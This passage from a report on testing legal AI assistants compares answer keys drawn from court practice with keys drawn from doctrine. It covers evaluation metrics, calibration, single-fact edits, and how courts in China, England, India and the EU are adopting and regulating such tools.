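If the judges' decisions are the answer key, an assistant that ignores the papers and always recommends Nebraska law scores 17 points higher than one that applies the law perfectly.

The two keys differ in nearly half of these cases, which is unusual. If they agreed in 95 of every 100 cases, an assistant that perfectly matched practice and one that perfectly applied doctrine would score only five points apart on either key. To find out which kind they had, testers would need to look at the five cases where the keys differ.

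Testers also have to decide how strict the doctrinal key should be. Posner and Saran think the law might allow either answer under South Dakota's standard. If testers accepted both, the judges' score would rise from 52 to 95 percent. But an assistant that knew only Wyoming's rule could then get a perfect score, because any answer would pass in South Dakota. Where the law leaves a question open, testers therefore have to examine more than the answer.

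### Agreement with outcomes

A practice-matching assistant is supposed to agree with courts, so the obvious answer key is the record of their decisions. Testers still have to choose a statistic to measure that agreement. In *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij used 14,910 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which found a violation in 81.55 percent of them. A program that always answered "violation" would be right just as often. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted violations that were real with the share of real violations the program caught, would be 89.83, higher than the best published result they cite.

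They recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient instead. Let TP and TN be the numbers of violations and non-violations that a program predicts correctly, FP the number of violations it predicts wrongly, and FN the number it misses. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for random guesses, and −1 for predictions that are always wrong. A program that always gives the same answer scores 0. One system caught 94 percent of the violations but also predicted a violation in 65 percent of cases where the Court had found none. Its accuracy was about 89 percent, but its coefficient works out to only 0.29.

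Deciding whose decision should count is harder. Steging and Zbiegień call a label indeterminate when someone's intervention determined the outcome and nobody can know what would have happened without it. For example, no court rules on a case if the parties settle, and no appeal court reviews a judgment if the loser accepts it. Excluding such cases makes the data unrepresentative, but including them means guessing their labels. This problem differs from the gaps in the law that interested the legal realists, because the law can be clear in a case that settles.

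In Strasbourg, the Grand Chamber might have decided some of the Chambers' cases differently. Steging and Zbiegień therefore took Grand Chamber rulings on Article 6 as the truth and treated Chamber rulings as uncertain stand-ins for them. They trained a language model on judgments from before 2015, labelling the Chamber cases in nine different ways, and tested it on later ones. The table gives the average Matthews coefficient for each method, multiplied by 100:

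| Treatment of Chamber cases in training | 34 Grand Chamber test cases | 871 Chamber test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's ruling | −5 | 14 |
| Leave Chamber cases out | 19 | 0 |
| Leave them out, and give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | 23 | 1 |
| Copy the result of the most similar Grand Chamber case | 5 | 9 |
| Use each judge's vote as a separate label | −6 | 16 |
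| Use the share of judges who voted for a violation | 2 | 14 |
| Label as a violation if any judge voted for one | 1 | 12 |
| Label as no violation if any judge voted against one | 4 | 14 |
| Keep only unanimous rulings | 1 | 15 |

The models trained only on Grand Chamber rulings did best on Grand Chamber cases and no better than guessing on Chamber cases. Keeping the Chamber's ruling, as most researchers do, had the opposite effect. The choice-of-law example has the same pattern, but the split is between judges and doctrine rather than between two levels of one court.

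The Grand Chamber scores are very uncertain, though, because they rest on 34 test cases and, for most methods, varied widely between training runs. The models that used only Grand Chamber rulings had just 116 cases to learn from in each run. Grand Chamber cases are also long, and the model could process only the beginning and end of more than half of those in the training data. Steging and Zbiegień do not claim that any of the nine methods is best. More strikingly, the prediction for a single case could change greatly depending on the method. In one ordinary Chamber case, the predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 when one judge's vote was enough to label a training case a violation, and 0.02 when the training data included only unanimous rulings. Steging and Zbiegień examined the case and found no clear reason for the difference.

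Chamber rulings seem a reasonable answer key for an assistant that advises a Chamber, because they stand unless the Grand Chamber replaces them, which it seldom does. The doubt about these rulings matters more when the assistant advises the Grand Chamber or warns a trial judge about a possible reversal. A label can also depend on when testers collect it. In *Hilburn*, the Kansas case about an injured passenger, a tester working before June 2019 would have recorded that the cap applied, and one working later would have recorded that it did not.

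### The quality of the reasoning

When testers score only outcomes, an assistant gets full marks for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, graded the reasoning separately. They gave GPT-5.4 recent Strasbourg cases on Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. The Court analyses these cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

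Raina and colleagues compared three prompts. The first gave only basic instructions, the second listed steps written by a legal expert, and the third made the model work out the steps from the Court's guide to the article. Three senior law students then compared the model's analyses with the Court's and rated how fully they dealt with each step.

| Prompt | Students' rating, out of 5 | Accuracy |
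|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 3.95 | 0.82 |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 0.77 |
| The Court's guide | 4.22 | 0.77 |
| Always answering "violation" | not rated | 0.77 |

The expert's steps produced the best reasoning but no better predictions. The gap between 0.82 and 0.77 accuracy is one case out of 22. Across 60 rated analyses, the quality of the reasoning had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the prediction was correct. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not a good proxy for the quality of reasoning.

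That is sound advice for testers, but the study could hardly have detected a link between better reasoning and better predictions. Only five of the 22 cases ended without a violation, and most of the ratings were 4 or 5. A larger and more varied set of cases might still show a link.

One of the weaker analyses concerned *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. Given the expert's steps, the model wrote that its analysis "strongly supports" finding the interference unlawful, but moved to the next step without deciding. The Court had quickly settled this point because the parties agreed that the measure had a legal basis. They had said so in submissions that the model never received, so the model's low mark for this step partly reflects what the researchers left out of the file. The model also missed a practical concern that persuaded the Court, that loose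 printouts can hide messages from outside and prison staff cannot check large numbers of them.

The students used the Court's own assessment as their key. If a judgment leaves out the judges' real reasons, as the realists suspect, an assistant that stated them would gain nothing and might lose marks. The same problem affects a much larger test by Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. They turned court judgments into about 24,000 trees, each containing the parties' opposing arguments and the court's conclusions, and graded models on how many of the issues they covered and how many they got right. Keeping the two scores separate is useful because when Lee and colleagues used the trees to train a model, its conclusions became more accurate but it covered fewer issues. A judge relying on that model might never learn that one of the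 parties had raised another point.

Grading by hand is slow, so researchers often use language models as graders. Raina and colleagues tried three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The models' marks for how fully the analyses dealt with each step correlated only weakly with the students' average marks, at between 0.16 and 0.33. The models agreed with one another more than the students did, which Raina and colleagues take as a sign that the models share a pattern that differs from human judgment.

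The students' marks were a weak standard, however. They were usually within a point of one another, but after allowing for chance their agreement was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so no grader could match them closely. Still, the students and the graders ranked the three prompts in the same order.

*LEXam* (2025), a test built from 340 law exams, had better results with automated grading. It combined several model graders and found that their marks closely matched those of human experts. Its open questions came with reference answers and guidance on the reasoning a good answer should contain. Automated grading may therefore work when lawyers have written a detailed marking guide, but testers should check it on answers ranging from very poor to very good.

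### Whether a system has learned the rule

Where testers know the rule, they can check whether a system has learned each part of it. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, propose doing this in three steps:

1. Measure the system's accuracy on ordinary cases, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. With the help of someone who knows the law, write test cases in which the result depends on a single condition.
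3. Score the system on those cases separately.

One test used an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions, including having reached pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Another condition required the claimant to live less than 50 miles away if the spouse was an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if an out-patient. Small neural networks trained on 2,400 artificial cases were about 99 percent accurate on similar cases. But they were right only 50 to 53 percent of the time when age and sex alone decided the result, and 50 percent of the time when distance alone did.

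The networks could do well on ordinary cases because most unsuccessful claims failed several conditions. A rule containing only four of the six conditions would have classified almost 99 percent of the cases correctly. The researchers then trained new networks on data in which every unsuccessful claim failed exactly one condition. With 50,000 such cases, these networks were at least 97 percent accurate on both targeted tests.

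Steging and colleagues also tested part of Dutch tort law, under which a person must repair damage only if the wrongful act can be imputed to them. They formalised the law with ten yes-or-no features, which give 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about a third of these were 98 to 99 percent accurate. But according to the study, when the act could not be imputed to the person, the networks still found a duty to repair the damage 87.5 percent of the time. The study's accuracy figures for the same test imply a lower error rate, roughly 50 to 70 percent, but even that would mean the networks had largely failed to learn the condition.

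Language models can have the same weakness. In the road accident experiment, GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the parties lived, even under Wyoming's rule. That answer is right when people crash in their home state, so a test of only such accidents would have missed the error. To find it, testers need cases in which the parties live in one state and crash in another.

This method works only for rules with a known answer in every case, such as rules about the place of an accident or an age limit. It cannot show whether an assistant understands what a "reasonable time" for a trial is, because lawyers would disagree about many of the test cases.

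Testers can also look for signs that a system relies on something irrelevant. Santosh and colleagues recommend comparing it with very simple programs that see only the length of the text or single words. In their experiments, such a program scored almost as well as the neural networks. When that happens, a high score is weak evidence that the more complex system has learned any law.

### Changing one fact at a time

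Controlled variation means changing only one fact in a case and seeing whether the answer changes. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, divide such edits into two groups. Some should alter the decision, such as making an intentional act negligent or adding grounds for self-defence. Others should not, such as changing the defendant's sex or wealth, rewording the facts, or citing a statute that does not apply.

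Chen and colleagues measure "invariance", the share of irrelevant edits after which the answer stays the same, and "change alignment", the share of relevant edits after which it changes. Both are necessary because a program that always convicts has perfect invariance but never changes its answer after a relevant edit. Chen and colleagues also check whether the answers are correct, because a program that always gave the wrong verdict would score 100 percent on both measures.

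Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 criminal charges in China. In each pair, the facts of one case establish the charge, while the other case changes a single decisive condition so that they no longer do. Models often convicted in both. Testers have to score the two cases together, because developers could reduce wrongful convictions by making a model readier to acquit everyone. When Wang and colleagues adjusted a model's internal state enough to correct a wrongful conviction, the same adjustment often weakened the model's correct conviction in the matching case.

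If testers create weak cases by deleting evidence, a model may also learn to acquit whenever the text is short. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues included some cases in a second set that lack non-essential details but still have enough evidence to convict. The pairs in the main set are partly artificial, because the researchers generated the altered versions and criminal lawyers inspected only a sample.

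*LLMs on Trial* (2025) edited real court documents, changing one legally irrelevant fact at a time, and gave the model each version in a separate query. This is a sensible precaution, because a model given both versions together could infer the purpose of the test.

In the South Dakota cases, a tester could delete the fact that the driver moved to another state after the accident. The recommendation should stay the same. If it changes, the assistant is probably making the judges' mistake about where the parties lived.

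Tests that change one fact in a case also need an answer key. In the war crimes appeal, a practice-matching assistant should respond strongly to a change in the defendant's character, as the judges did, while a doctrine-applying assistant should ignore it. In the road accident case, where sympathy made almost no difference to the judges, neither assistant should respond to it. A lawyer can work out from the law how a doctrine-applying assistant should respond. Court records can't show how a practice-matching assistant should respond, because no court decides the same case twice with one fact changed. Testers need experiments on judges for that, and those experiments are few and small.

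### Confidence and divided courts

Outcome labels do not distinguish a ruling decided by four votes to three from a unanimous one. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) added the judges' votes to a collection of Strasbourg cases containing 17,604 decisions on whether a state violated a particular article. The judges disagreed in only about 7 percent of these decisions, and a single judge dissented in some 60 percent of the divided Chamber votes. A model trained to predict violations scored 69 on unanimous decisions and 54 on divided ones, although the test set contained only 112 divided decisions.

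An assistant that gives probabilities should also be calibrated. If it gives a 70 percent chance of a violation in each of 100 cases, the Court should find a violation in about 70 of them. Xu and colleagues distinguish calibration from matching how the judges split. Suppose a Chamber finds a violation by five votes to two. A forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of a violation finding at 95 percent, though only 71 percent of the judges voted for it.

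In their experiment, the two aims conflicted. They used a standard correction called temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number, here 5.5. In the toy model of custody cases, this would reduce a total from 1.8 to about 0.33 and the predicted chance of a violation from 86 to 58 percent. The correction cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 24 points to 3, but it widened the average gap between the model's probabilities and the judges' votes from 26 points to 37.

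The reason is that most of the decisions were unanimous but the model was often wrong, so it could be well calibrated only by expressing doubt that the judges did not have. On divided decisions, the correction narrowed the gap with the votes from 41 points to 28. Xu and colleagues do not count this as a success, because the correction had moved nearly all the probabilities towards 50 percent. Training a model directly on the votes improved its match with the judges only slightly.

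The assistant should report separately how likely the court is to find a violation and how divided its judges are likely to be. A judge could use both estimates, but a divided vote does not prove that the law is unsettled, because one dissenter among seven may have made a mistake.

The Brier score is a simple way to test the probabilities an assistant states. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) defines it as the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the probability the assistant assigned to its answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. If an assistant is right 70 percent of the time and always states 70 percent, its average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The same assistant would score 0.30 if it always claimed certainty and 0.25 if it always stated 50 percent. An assistant therefore gets its best expected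 score by stating its real level of confidence.

*ConfidenceBench* uses four-option questions and treats a refusal as a random guess made with 25 percent confidence, so that a model cannot look better calibrated by skipping hard questions. In a legal test with two possible answers, the equivalent would be 50 percent. But an assistant that declines to choose may be right if the law leaves the choice to the judge. A doctrine-applying assistant therefore needs some test questions for which "the law does not settle this" is the correct answer, and it should lose marks for giving that answer when a fixed rule settles the question.

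### A test plan for each kind of assistant

For a practice-matching assistant, the tests should establish whether it predicts a particular court and whether it responds to the same things as that court's judges:

1. Name the court and the level whose decisions form the key. Report settled cases, and cases that a higher court might have decided differently, separately.
2. Give the assistant only documents that existed before the decision. Test it on cases later than those in its training data, with violations and non-violations in their real proportions.
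3. Compare it with a program that always gives the commonest outcome and with one that sees only superficial features, such as the length of the file. Report the Matthews coefficient as well as the accuracy.
4. Use enough cases. If an assistant is about 80 percent accurate, it takes roughly 250 cases to measure its accuracy to within five points either way.
5. Score its probabilities with the Brier score, and give separate results for unanimous and divided decisions.
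6. Make the same edits that researchers have tried on judges, and compare how far the assistant's answers move with how far the judges' did.

For a doctrine-applying assistant, the hardest part is writing the key:

1. Ask several lawyers to answer the test questions independently before they see any of the assistant's answers, with "open" as a permitted answer. If they disagree after discussing a question, treat it as open.
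2. For each condition in a rule, include cases that depend on that condition alone. Use matched pairs, and give credit only if both answers are right.
3. Ask every question many times, and make irrelevant edits in separate queries. The answers should stay the same.
4. Have lawyers grade the reasons for coverage and correctness, using a list of issues drawn from the doctrine as well as from past judgments. Use automated graders only after checking them against the lawyers' marks.
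5. Change the law in the file. If testers add *Hilburn* to the Kansas materials, the assistant should stop treating the cap as settled. A very good one would also question whether *Hilburn* covers damages set by a judge.
6. Run the assistant on real decided cases as well, but have lawyers examine each disagreement with the court before counting it as an error. Sometimes the court will have misread the file, as many of the South Dakota judges did, and sometimes the lawyers will find that their own key was too strict.

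## What courts have adopted and what their rules require

Courts that adopt AI assistants rarely say whether the software should match past practice or apply doctrine. They describe tasks, such as finding cases or summarising files, and promise that a human will decide. Whether the software follows past practice or doctrine then depends on details that get little attention, such as how a search tool ranks results or who gets the warning when a judge departs from the usual sentence.

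### China's similar-case search and deviation alerts

Chinese judges must search for similar past cases in some disputes, which is closer to applying doctrine than it sounds. Some courts also use software that raises an alert when a draft judgment departs from past ones, which clearly favours past practice.

Rules from 2020, which the Library of Congress' *China* (2020) summarises, require a search when the principles for deciding a case are unclear or courts have not yet agreed on them. A judge must also search before taking a case to her court's adjudication committee, or when a court president or division head tells her to. The rules list four groups of cases, and a judge who finds a similar case in one group need not search the others:

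1. Guiding Cases issued by the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court.
2. That court's model cases and its own judgments.
3. Reference cases and judgments from the province's high court.
4. Judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court.

A judge "should refer to" a Guiding Case unless it conflicts with later law, and may consider other cases but need not follow them. If a party relies on a Guiding Case, the court must state in its judgment whether it referred to the case and why. The rules therefore rank cases by authority, unlike the Strasbourg prediction models. Outside the Guiding Cases, they also give preference to judgments from the last three years, which limits the influence of older practice.

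Precedents in China are not generally binding. A court can quote a Guiding Case as one of its reasons but cannot cite it as the legal basis for a decision. China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, therefore compares similar cases to tutorials with worked examples of how to apply a statute. The blog Supreme People's Court Monitor suggests the main motive for the search is arguably administrative consistency within the court system. If so, the search is even more about following what courts do, because consistency only requires courts to agree with one another, even if they misread the statute.

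The alerts compare the judge's draft with a prediction. In Jiangsu province, the high court's platform reads the case file, predicts a sentence, and issues a warning if the actual sentence deviates from the prediction by more than a fixed threshold, according to the University of Oxford's *China* (2025). Suppose it predicts 20 months for a theft and the threshold is 30 percent of the prediction. If a new statute raises the minimum to 27 months, then until someone updates the predictions, a lawful sentence of 27 months triggers a warning (it deviates by 35 percent) and an unlawful one of 20 months does not. The platform has a separate module for correcting errors, which might catch the unlawful sentence.

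Who receives a warning matters as much as how it is calculated. The Diplomat (2019) described systems that automatically alerted a judge's superiors, mainly about criminal sentences. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, found that judges had to justify departures to their court's leadership before proceeding. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo drew on fieldwork and documents, and remarks from individual courts cannot show how common this is.

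Official policy gives judges more protection. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) allow AI results only as supplementary references and give every user the right to decline AI assistance. They also encourage courts to develop deviation warnings. Caixin Global's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. But the right to ignore the software gives little protection to a judge who then has to explain herself to the head of her court.

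The alerts have some merit. A sentence twice as long as usual deserves a second look, and a warning at the draft stage comes early enough to help the defendant. Showing the alerts only to the judge would keep most of that benefit without putting her under pressure from her superiors.

The published evaluations mostly measure speed. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), Shenzhen's intermediate court built a system that retrieves precedents and generates the reasoning for judgments. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, about 50 percent more than the year before, and that dozens more cities are due to get the system. The caseload figures come from the court itself and do not measure whether the judgments got better or worse.

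Figures from Shanghai come closer to measuring quality. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations made with AI support and 65.6 percent of those made without it, according to the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026). The higher rate shows closer agreement with judicial practice, but not whether the sentences were legally correct. Shanghai's criminal case system, the 206 System, also produces sentencing recommendations for both judges and prosecutors, so they may sometimes agree because they have seen the same one.

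### An arbitrator developed with past awards

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes between two parties who agree to use it and argue their case entirely in writing. The association developed it using more than 1,500 of its past construction awards and refined it with help from human arbitrators. The parties submit their claims and documents, and the system summarises them, analyses the merits and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

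A system built on past awards could be either kind of assistant. It could learn from them how to organise an analysis of a construction contract and then apply the contract as written, or it could learn what arbitrators tend to award. Suppose a contract denies payment for extra work unless the owner has ordered it in writing, but arbitrators have usually awarded payment when the owner watched the work without objecting. A practice-matching draft would award payment, while a doctrine-applying draft would refuse it unless the governing law treats the owner's silence as giving up the right to a written order. An outsider would need to know what the association's testers counted as a correct draft to tell which kind it has built.

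The case for matching practice is stronger in arbitration than in court. Llewellyn thought experienced decision-makers in trades like construction had a reliable sense of what was fair, and the parties have agreed to arbitrate, possibly because they want that sense applied. No legislature's decision is at stake when they are arguing only about their own contract. But most awards are confidential, so a builder cannot look up the practice the system may have learned. Courts also seldom review an arbitrator's legal mistakes, so the human arbitrator's check on the system matters more than a trial judge's would.

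### Research tools in England and India

In June 2026 the UK government announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. Developers would first test them in "highly controlled environments", according to the government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) noted that the technology was "yet to be developed". The Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for a thorough evaluation of the pilot.

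Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants* reports that the planned assistants would work like paralegals, taking in case material, summarising documents, researching precedents and helping to manage files. They would play no part in judicial decisions. Judges also plan to use a separate tool that identifies cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings together. Predicting whether a case is ready is harmless for this purpose, because the court can check the prediction on the day of the trial and it does not indicate who should win.

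India's Legal Research Analysis Assistant, developed by the government's National Informatics Centre, was also still in pilot testing in July 2026, along with a second tool that transcribes and translates judges' dictation, according to *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026). The law minister told parliament that the policies of the Supreme Court and the High Courts would help determine how judges use such tools, but gave no test results. The *White Paper on AI* (2025), a study of AI in the Indian judiciary, puts overreliance on unverified outputs first in its list of risks.

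Neither England nor India has openly chosen between the two designs. Research tools supply legal materials and leave the answer to the judge, but whether they favour doctrine depends on how they rank their results. If a tool ranks cases by factual similarity, the judge first sees what courts have done in comparable situations, including routine rulings that bind nobody, whereas ranking by the authority of the court first shows her what she has to follow. China's 2020 rules address ranking openly, and England and India would do well to settle it before their pilots end.

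### Rules in England and Wales

The judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on October 9, 2026. AI may support judges but may not decide the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. A steering group led by the senior judge responsible for AI assesses new tools before judges can use them. The judiciary has so far tested lower-risk tasks, including transcription, redaction and building chronologies.

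One of the statement's requirements suits a doctrine-applying assistant better, although the statement does not mention either design. The judge responsible for a case must have every AI output "reviewed, verified and approved" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). A judge can check a quotation from a statute in a minute, but to check a forecast that 70 percent of her colleagues would refuse an application, she would have to study how accurate the model's forecasts have been over many cases. If the assistant lists the earlier judgments behind its figure, she can at least read those.

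The ban on displacing discretion is harder to apply. A list of sentences in comparable cases probably complies, since judges have always looked at such lists. An alert that required a judge to justify an unusual sentence to a superior would probably violate the ban. A single recommended figure falls in between, and the steering group will have to decide how much it may influence the judge.

Approved tools must also have web access disabled. This protects confidential papers, but an assistant that applies doctrine can then take a new ruling into account only if someone adds it to the assistant's materials or the makers update the model.

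The position statement coexists with the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance says AI may help summarise long texts but warns judges against using it for legal research or analysis. The Crown Court assistants are supposed to research precedents, so the judiciary will have to revise that advice or make an exception for tools that pass their trials.

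### European rules

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. The category also covers similar systems in arbitration and mediation, so a European version of the construction arbitrator could fall within it. It excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

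The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this category's duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Courts and suppliers should check the Act's current text before relying on either date.

The Act imposes the same duties on suppliers of both designs. They must examine their training data for bias, keep records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and resist the tendency to trust it too much. They must also state how accurate it is, but the Act does not define a correct answer. One supplier could report how often its system agrees with past judgments and another how often its system agrees with a panel of lawyers, so a court would learn very little from comparing the two percentages.

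Under one exemption in the Act, a system may fall outside the high-risk category if it only detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Software that examines final judgments for unusual patterns might qualify. An alert about an unfinished draft looks much less likely to qualify, because its purpose is to influence what the judge does next.

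The Council of Europe, the organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, comes closest to taking a side. Its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in 2018. The charter isn't binding, but it encourages better tools for searching case-law. It also urges extreme caution about systems that show judges the mass of their colleagues' decisions and try to tie them to it, on the grounds that a large number of decisions cannot replace the law. This objection applies to an assistant that prescribes the usual answer, but leaves room for one that only reports it. The charter is also open to using AI to draw up scales of compensation in some civil disputes, if courts take precautions with the method.

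France has gone further in restricting the study of judges' practice. Its 2019 justice reform prohibits anyone from reusing the identities of judges or court registry staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work. The ban has the reasonable aims of protecting judges from pressure and stopping litigants from seeking out a favourable judge. It rules out modelling a named judge, but developers could still train an assistant on a whole court's record without the judges' names, so the ban does not favour doctrine over practice.

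It can also hide a problem that such an assistant would make worse. Suppose one judge grants 20 percent of similar requests and another grants 80 percent. It would be lawful to model the whole court and report the average, 50 percent, as its practice. But a researcher who published a comparison of the two judges by name would be committing a crime, even though the public would learn much more from it about whether the court treats people equally.

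### Keeping the two answers apart

A court does not have to choose one design for every purpose. It could give the judge a legal analysis first and statistics on past practice only afterwards. In the Wyoming accident case, the software could work like this:

1. The assistant sets out Wyoming's rule, the Kansas statute and any ruling on whether the cap is valid, and states whether the law settles the question.
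2. The judge writes a provisional answer with her reasons, and the software saves it.
3. She can then open the record of past practice, which gives the number of comparable cases, their results and links to the judgments.
4. If she changes her answer, she records the legal ground for the change.

The fourth step keeps her from treating the statistics as a reason in themselves. If the record shows that many judges avoided the cap, she can read their judgments to find out why. Some may rely on the public policy exception, a legal argument she can accept or reject, and others may have got a fact wrong.

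Past practice can properly play a larger role where the law leaves an amount open. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022) suggests showing judges similar cases and their sentences without a prediction. Suppose the five most similar assaults led to sentences of 10, 14, 15, 22 and 36 months. A model that gave only the average would report about 19 months. A judge who saw all five could notice that the 36-month case involved a weapon and leave it out, which would lower the average to about 15 months.

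The other way to separate the answers is to keep statistics on practice out of pending cases and use them to audit the court. Once judgments are final, the court could compare them with what an assistant that applies doctrine would have recommended. If a court leaned against the cap as strongly as the judges in the accident experiment did, it would apply the cap about 150 fewer times in 1,000 judgments than the law called for. Lawyers could read a sample of the disagreements and sort them into mistakes, open uses of an exception, and legitimate choices under a standard. The court could respond to the mistakes with training. If many judges had openly called the cap unjust, that would be worth reporting to the legislature.

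An audit can also show what good judges notice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. When the researchers gave a model extra information from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the other judges' decisions less accurately. This suggests that the better judges were using useful information that the algorithm lacked. The sample is small, and the method needs a later event that shows who was right, which most legal disputes lack.

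An audit may use similar software to a Chinese deviation alert, but it comes after the judgment. Its results can go to the judges or to the public as totals for the whole court, so no superior can use it to change the result of a particular case. The Council of Europe's charter favours giving judges detailed information about their own work if it is for their use alone. In France, auditors would have to avoid comparing identifiable judges. The main drawback is that an audit comes too late for the people whose cases it examines, unless the court is willing to reopen those cases.

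### The anchoring objection

Showing a judge both answers may still anchor her decision, even if the software labels them carefully. According to the European Chinese Law Research Hub, prosecutors in Shanghai who saw the AI's recommended sentence first found it very difficult to depart from it, even when the case might have warranted a different one. US guidelines in EDRM's *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* warn judges about anchoring and about confirmation bias, the tendency to accept an AI answer because it fits what one already believes. Two answers could make confirmation bias worse, because a judge could stop at the one that suits her, whether that is the statistics if she dislikes the cap or the legal analysis if she likes it.

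Even if the tool puts doctrine first, that first answer can anchor the judge. Under South Dakota's standard, a confident analysis applying the law of the state where the parties lived might keep her from considering the place of the accident. Writing down her own view before seeing any AI output would better protect her independence, but she would have to do most of the work unaided, and courts are adopting these tools largely to save time. A busy judge might also type a few words just to unlock the next screen.

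It is uncertain how strong the effect would be. *Man and machine* reports that algorithmic recommendations had only a modest effect on people's predictions in laboratory studies, and that people often overrode them in practice. But most of that research concerns predictions about defendants. A judge may be more willing to reject a risk score than a well-written legal argument or a figure showing that her decisions differ from her colleagues'.

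Before adopting such a system, a court could measure this by giving judges the same test case and randomly assigning them to see only the legal analysis, only the statistics, both in either order, or neither. If judges who saw the analysis followed by the statistics avoided the cap more often than those who saw only the analysis, the court should check their reasons. A legal argument from the earlier judgments would be a reason to show the record. If the judges had simply moved towards the majority, the court would do better to use the statistics only for audits, not in pending cases.
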